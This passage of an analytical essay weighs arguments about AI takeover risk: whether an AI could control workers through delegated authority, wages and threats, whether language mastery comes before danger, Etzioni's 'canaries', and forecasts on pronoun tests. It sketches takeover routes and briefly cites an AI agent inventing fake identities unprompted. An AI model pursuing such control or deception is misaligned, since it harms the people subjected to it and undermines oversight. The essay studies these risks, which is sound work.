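The counter-argument is that people are removing this obstacle themselves. Businesses have good reason to keep automating work because machines can be cheaper, faster or more accurate. Sotala lists a high level of existing automation among the factors that make an attack by an AI more likely, because it reduces the AI's dependence on workers. He also cites estimates from 2013 and 2017 that existing techniques could automate about half of paid work. Those estimates cover only what machines could do in principle, and don't show that any industry could run without its remaining staff.

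Sotala discusses another way AIs could outgrow their need for people. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2008 that AIs that think faster than humans would always do better by trading and working with one another than with humans. He imagined an AI economy growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about five billion in ten years, doubling roughly every seven months. Such an economy might become more powerful than the human one without the AIs persuading anybody. But Hall was counting minds, and the growth would also require enough machinery to carry out their decisions.

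Delegated authority could help an AI take over before automation is complete. Suppose that software already assigns shifts, approves purchases and pays wages at a power company. A technician who already gets her daily jobs from it has no reason to ask who chose them, so the AI doesn't have to persuade her. People who want to stop the AI have to convince her that the instructions are no longer legitimate, tell her whose orders to follow instead, and find another way to pay her.

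How long this would last depends on whether people could still run the company without the software. If they had kept the old procedures and practised them, they might regain control in days. In the gradual takeover Sotala describes, people know the arrangement is risky but have built so much around it, and profit so much from it, that they put off changing it. An AI in that position might need very little skill with people until they seriously tried to remove it. It would then have to keep enough of them on its side, frighten them, or manage without them.

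No country can run its power stations, ports and chip factories without human workers, so an AI that took control today would need influence over a great many people. It might get much of that influence through wages, threats and routine instructions, without changing anyone's opinion. If machines could one day do all of the workers' jobs, including making and repairing machines, premise 1 would no longer hold.

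## Does language have to come first, and was failure at it reassuring?

Etzioni expected machines to master language before they became dangerous, and he took their trouble with pronouns as a sign that the danger was far off. That forecast could be wrong even if an AI needs influence over people to take or keep control, because dealing with people could be the last skill it learns.

### Would understanding language bring everything else with it?

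In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom claims that a machine with an adult's understanding of language would very probably already have general intelligence or be a short step away from it. If he is right, engineers can't solve language first and leave the rest of intelligence for later, because a machine would need nearly all the rest to understand language that well.

The idea was familiar. A problem is *AI-complete* if solving it amounts to creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities. *AI-Complete*, by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, gives language as an example, because understanding whatever people might write seems to require broad general knowledge. Understanding the trophy sentence requires facts about containers, the councilmen sentence requires facts about politics, and other sentences could be about any other subject.

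The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes certain hard problems in mathematics. Mathematicians have shown how to translate a huge class of problems into any NP-complete one, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class. Nobody has shown a comparable way to translate other tasks into understanding language. Putting a task into words isn't enough, because a machine could understand a question without being able to answer it, just as a patient can understand "What is causing my illness?" without knowing the answer.

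The way people learn gives Bostrom's claim better support. An adult who reads well can pick up law, chemistry or plumbing from books and ask questions when stuck. A machine with the same ability could learn almost any skill that people have written about. This is a reason to think the remaining step would be short, but not that the machine would already have taken it.

People on both sides of the dispute about AI risk treated skill in conversation as evidence of human-level AI. Etzioni wrote in 2020 that passing the Turing test would show that such AI had already arrived. The AI risk researcher Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, treated an AI that seems "pretty smart in interaction and conversation" as already an AGI. Years later, a reader commenting on the essay asked whether this meant ChatGPT was an AGI.

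### What happened instead

| Year | What machines could do |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go, while the best program in the pronoun contest gets 58% |
| 2019 | A language model gets 90% on the standard pronoun questions |
| 2025 | Until April, no model can complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises |
| 2026 | Agents still fail at many long tasks, but one completes a simulated network attack that would take people about 20 hours |

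Language models therefore did well on pronoun tests about six years before any could do work of that length on its own. Either Bostrom's claim was false, or the models that passed the tests didn't understand language as an adult does.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasons for both explanations. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He considers "general intelligence" a meaningless concept. If he is right, skill with language has no special tendency to bring skill at planning, and Bostrom's claim is false.

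Aaronson, a computer scientist, admits he can't define general intelligence but thinks an example is enough. An AI that said whatever Einstein would say, a thousand times faster, would, he says, count as superintelligent to almost anyone. Pinker replies that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, for instance, Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Even if Aaronson is right, his example shows only that a superintelligence is possible in principle, not that mastering language leads to one.

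Pinker also argues that GPT-3 is a text extrapolator. People use language mainly to express their intentions and recognise other people's, and he says nobody designed GPT-3 to do either. On this view, the models passed without an adult's understanding, so their success can't refute a claim about machines that have it.

This second explanation would be circular if the only evidence that a model lacks understanding were that it can't do everything else, because then nothing could count against Bostrom's claim. But there is separate evidence about language itself. Kocijan and colleagues report that models that resolved pronouns in 2021 often couldn't pick out the right explanation for the answer, and GPT-4o usually overlooked ambiguity unless prompted to look for it.

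The second explanation fits the models of 2019 to 2021 better. The models of 2026 are harder to judge, because they have improved at language and at long tasks together, which is roughly what Bostrom would predict. Six years might also be a short time in a field that began in the 1950s. The history shows that a machine can pass a respected test of language while most other abilities are still years away, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's claim.

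Yudkowsky offers a general reason to expect this. People are unsure how much thought a task requires, so the first impressive tasks machines manage tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some had expected that only progress towards AGI would produce a machine chess champion. Deep Blue won with methods that didn't carry over to other problems, so its victory mostly showed that chess was easier than it looked. He thought AlphaGo's methods were more general and took its victory more seriously.

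Pronoun questions fall somewhere between the two. Some contained shortcuts, but GPT-3 did well on the questions with the same general method that let it write essays and computer code.

### Could an AI learn language last?

A superintelligence would, by definition, know language or soon be able to learn it, but it might master other skills first. An AI that was excellent at physics, engineering and planning could notice that the sounds and marks people make help to predict what they will do. It could then study language to achieve its goals, as a spy learns the language of the country she is sent to.

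One reader of Yudkowsky's essay supposes that an AI needs abilities A, B and C to match people, and that engineers achieve them in that order. They keep improving the earlier abilities while they work on the later ones, so A and B are probably far beyond human level by the time C reaches it. If C is language, the AI would fail at pronouns until shortly before it became extremely dangerous, so its failures would not be reassuring.

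Game-playing systems are the only clear examples of superhuman skill without language, and they are limited ones. AlphaZero learned to play world-class Go in a few hours by playing against itself, without reading anything. In a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints with a critic's comments, Etzioni objects that AlphaZero hadn't substantially broadened its scope since 2017 and that people had framed the problem for it. Both objections are fair. A Go program also has no use for language, since nothing anyone says can change the position on the board.

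A more serious possibility comes from Yann LeCun, who argues that machines should learn mainly from video and from acting in the physical world. Long before they can say so, infants know that a dropped toy will fall, and people rarely write such things down. If LeCun is right, a machine could learn to predict and plan in the physical world first and add language later. So far, though, the most capable general systems have been trained on text.

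An AI that couldn't read would have to rediscover what people have already written down, which would be slow even for a very intelligent machine. A participant in an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* argues that even a genius isn't very dangerous when isolated and short of resources, and that people become dangerous when they form groups, coordinate and draw on existing knowledge. Reading would give an AI that knowledge, and some kind of language would help it coordinate. The same participant warns that a system far worse than people in some respects could still be extremely dangerous, so the argument doesn't prove that language must come first.

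An AI's skill with people could also lag behind its other skills for a reason that has little to do with reading. According to *Machine learning futures 6* (2016), people can think far more than they can communicate, while computers can pass on results about as fast as they produce them. The essay suggests that human emotional intelligence may come from this human limit, since people have to guess at what others can't tell them. An AI that developed among other computers would have less need to guess, and might have to learn about human minds separately. This is speculative, but it is one way an AI could be brilliant at engineering and poor at understanding people.

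### Far away is not the same as safe

Dafoe and Russell accepted in 2016 that superintelligence might be more than 25 years off, but they didn't find this reassuring. They pointed out that Bostrom's case rests on the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, not on an imminent breakthrough. Norbert Wiener described that problem in 1960, and Dafoe and Russell wrote that it was still unsolved.

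Dafoe and Russell also compared Etzioni's poll, which went to 193 people according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), with one by Bostrom, who had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level AI as well as its date. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that 67.5% of Etzioni's respondents chose "more than 25 years" and 7.5% chose something sooner, so his headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

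Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the rest, he wrote that they differed on "many of the details" and that time would tell. He didn't answer their main objection, that a danger shouldn't be left for later just because it is more than 25 years away.

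Yudkowsky repeats Russell's analogy that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. But the analogy assumes that the aliens are certainly coming, and that was one of the things in dispute.

### A forecast about pronouns

Yudkowsky's essay also describes a conference panel where most of the famous researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was Winograd schemas, on which the best recent result had been 50% or 60%. The panelist who gave that answer was quite confident that "we will not get 80, 90% on that regardless of the techniques people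 use".

Yudkowsky names neither the speaker nor the conference. It was probably the meeting whose programme Conn (2017) published in *Beneficial AI 2017*. That meeting held an eight-member panel on human-level AI on 7 January 2017, which included Etzioni, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Yudkowsky mentions that Hassabis was present. In his essay, which was out by mid-October 2017, Yudkowsky also gives the forecast about another year to run, which fits a meeting that January.

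If that is the right date, the forecast expired in January 2019 and was correct. The best score in 2018 on the standard questions was about 64%. Yudkowsky links to a paper reporting up to 70%, still short of 80%. Five months after the deadline, a system got 89.0% on GLUE's version of the questions, and in November 2019 another got 90.1% on the standard set.

The public was a little less certain. In *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, forecasters gave a 33% chance of significant progress by 2018. The site eventually declared the outcome ambiguous.

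Yudkowsky thinks the silence shows that the panel had no real model of future progress and was judging by how hard the work felt. One awkward moment is weak evidence for that, especially since the person who did answer was right. The dates support the narrower point that a correct and well-informed forecast for two years did not indicate what would happen in the third.

He also recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Like the Rutherford story, this example was chosen with hindsight. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader objects that AI has had the opposite problem, since it has been "ten years away" for longer than the reader has been alive. Both mistakes are common, so an expert's sense that something is far off is weak evidence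 of when it will happen.

Surveys don't solve this problem. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers that asked some of them when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. As a group, they gave this a 50% chance of happening within 44 years. Others were asked almost the same question about every *occupation*, and their figure was 121 years. One reader of the essay attributes the gap to the order of the questions. The second group had first given dates for increasingly difficult jobs, which may have pushed their last answer later. Even so, the way the questions were asked changed the answer by 77 years.

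### Etzioni's canaries

Yudkowsky argued that no event short of AGI itself would convince everyone that AGI was close. He compared the situation to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. A fire alarm gets people out of a building because everyone hears it and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He wrote that AI has no such alarm because people can always explain away a new achievement.

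Etzioni's canaries of 2020, named after the birds that warned miners of gas, were an attempt to provide one. He listed four:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems, by choosing what to learn, collecting the data and setting the goal.
- Self-driving cars that drive as well as people.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, deal with complications and consult colleagues.
- A limited Turing test, which an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa would pass by holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

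To show how far off the fourth was, Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." He then made the joke about pronouns, which in his own words is that when AI can't understand "it", "it's hard to believe it is poised to take over the world". This is a weaker claim than the version Mitchell quotes, in which AI "will" take over, because something that isn't poised to take over today might be in ten years.

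Alexa was a poor choice for the test. Its answer doesn't show whether it misunderstood the pronoun or had no advice about luggage. It was also a consumer product, not the best system available. Researchers at Etzioni's institute had reported the 90.1% score a few months earlier. Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of mistake in 2017, when he wrote that progress depends on the most advanced work in a field, not on what most people have seen.

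The critic in *Response to Oren Etzioni* agrees that most of the canaries would be real warnings, but he too doubts that a canary's collapse would leave the "ample time" Etzioni promises for designing off-switches and deciding what AI must never do. He compares the plan to funding disease control only after a local outbreak has begun. Etzioni compares planning for unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. The critic answers that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny, and that people insure their houses against less likely events.

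*New article from Oren Etzioni* argues, in Etzioni's favour, that engineers will have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors are widely used. Some preparation would therefore happen before those warning signs appeared, though the solutions might not work for a much more capable system.

In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni said that the canaries hadn't yet fallen. The fourth has since fallen, because models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments out-persuaded champion debaters in substantive conversations about public policy. The other three are harder to judge, because each requires human-level performance across a whole job, and people can argue indefinitely about whether a machine has reached it.

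### Etzioni's later views

Etzioni was already worried about narrower abilities. He told Stanford HAI that criminals had used fake audio to get people to transfer money, and that "the fabric of reality is under siege". His publication list at the University of Washington includes a 2019 article on preventing forgery by AI. In 2024 he founded TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that offered free tools for detecting political deepfakes.

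He didn't conclude that takeover was any closer. In 2022 he published an article arguing that progress in AI isn't the same as creating human intelligence in machines, and by the 2023 Aspen panel he was arguing that AI is a tool with no will of its own. That argument doesn't depend on language, so a perfect score on pronouns wouldn't affect it. It would be hard to defend if AI systems began to pursue goals that nobody had given them. AISI's report of an agent that invented fake identities without being told to deceive anyone is some evidence of that, though the agent was still working on a task that people had set.

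### What a failed test can show

A calculation shows how reassuring AI's failure to resolve pronouns should have been. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 AI systems could take over the world, that all 10 can resolve pronouns, and that half of the other 990 can too.

| | Resolves pronouns | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of takeover | 10 | 0 |
| Not capable | 495 | 495 |

None of the systems that fail is capable of takeover, so failure rules the danger out. Of the 505 that pass, 10 are capable, or about 2%, up from 1% before the test. In general, passing doubles the odds, because a capable system is twice as likely to pass as an incapable one (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2). Odds of 1 to 99, for example, become 2 to 99.

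Both results depend on the assumptions. A capable system might fail because of stray punctuation, as some programs did in 2016. If one of the ten capable systems did, a system that failed would have a 1 in 496 chance of being capable, or about 0.2%. Passing also becomes less informative as more systems manage it. If 95% of the incapable systems could resolve pronouns, a pass would raise the chance that a system is capable only from 1% to about 1.05%, which is closer to the situation in 2026.

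The calculation supports Etzioni on the programs of 2016. They weren't about to take over the world, and their trouble with pronouns was a good reason to think so. But the table describes systems that already exist, and Etzioni was also making a claim about future ones. Takeover could become possible three years after machines master pronouns, or thirty. The programs of 2016 would fail at pronouns in either case, so their failure is no evidence about how long the gap will be.

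A reader of Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls. After any number of failures, the expected wait is still 20 more rolls, even if the next roll turns out to be a 1.

Etzioni's best reply would be that nobody knows how many sides the die has. Suppose it is equally likely to have 20 or 200. After 40 failed rolls, the chance that it is the 20-sided one drops from 50% to about 14%, because a 20-sided die would probably have produced a 1 by then. Decades of failure at language were likewise some evidence that progress would be slow, but mainly progress in language, and machines got past the pronoun tests within four years of the 2016 contest. How long the remaining steps will take and how long it takes to prepare are separate questions. If preparation takes twenty years and a dangerous system arrives ten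 years after machines master pronouns, anyone who waited for that mastery before starting to prepare would be ready ten years too late.
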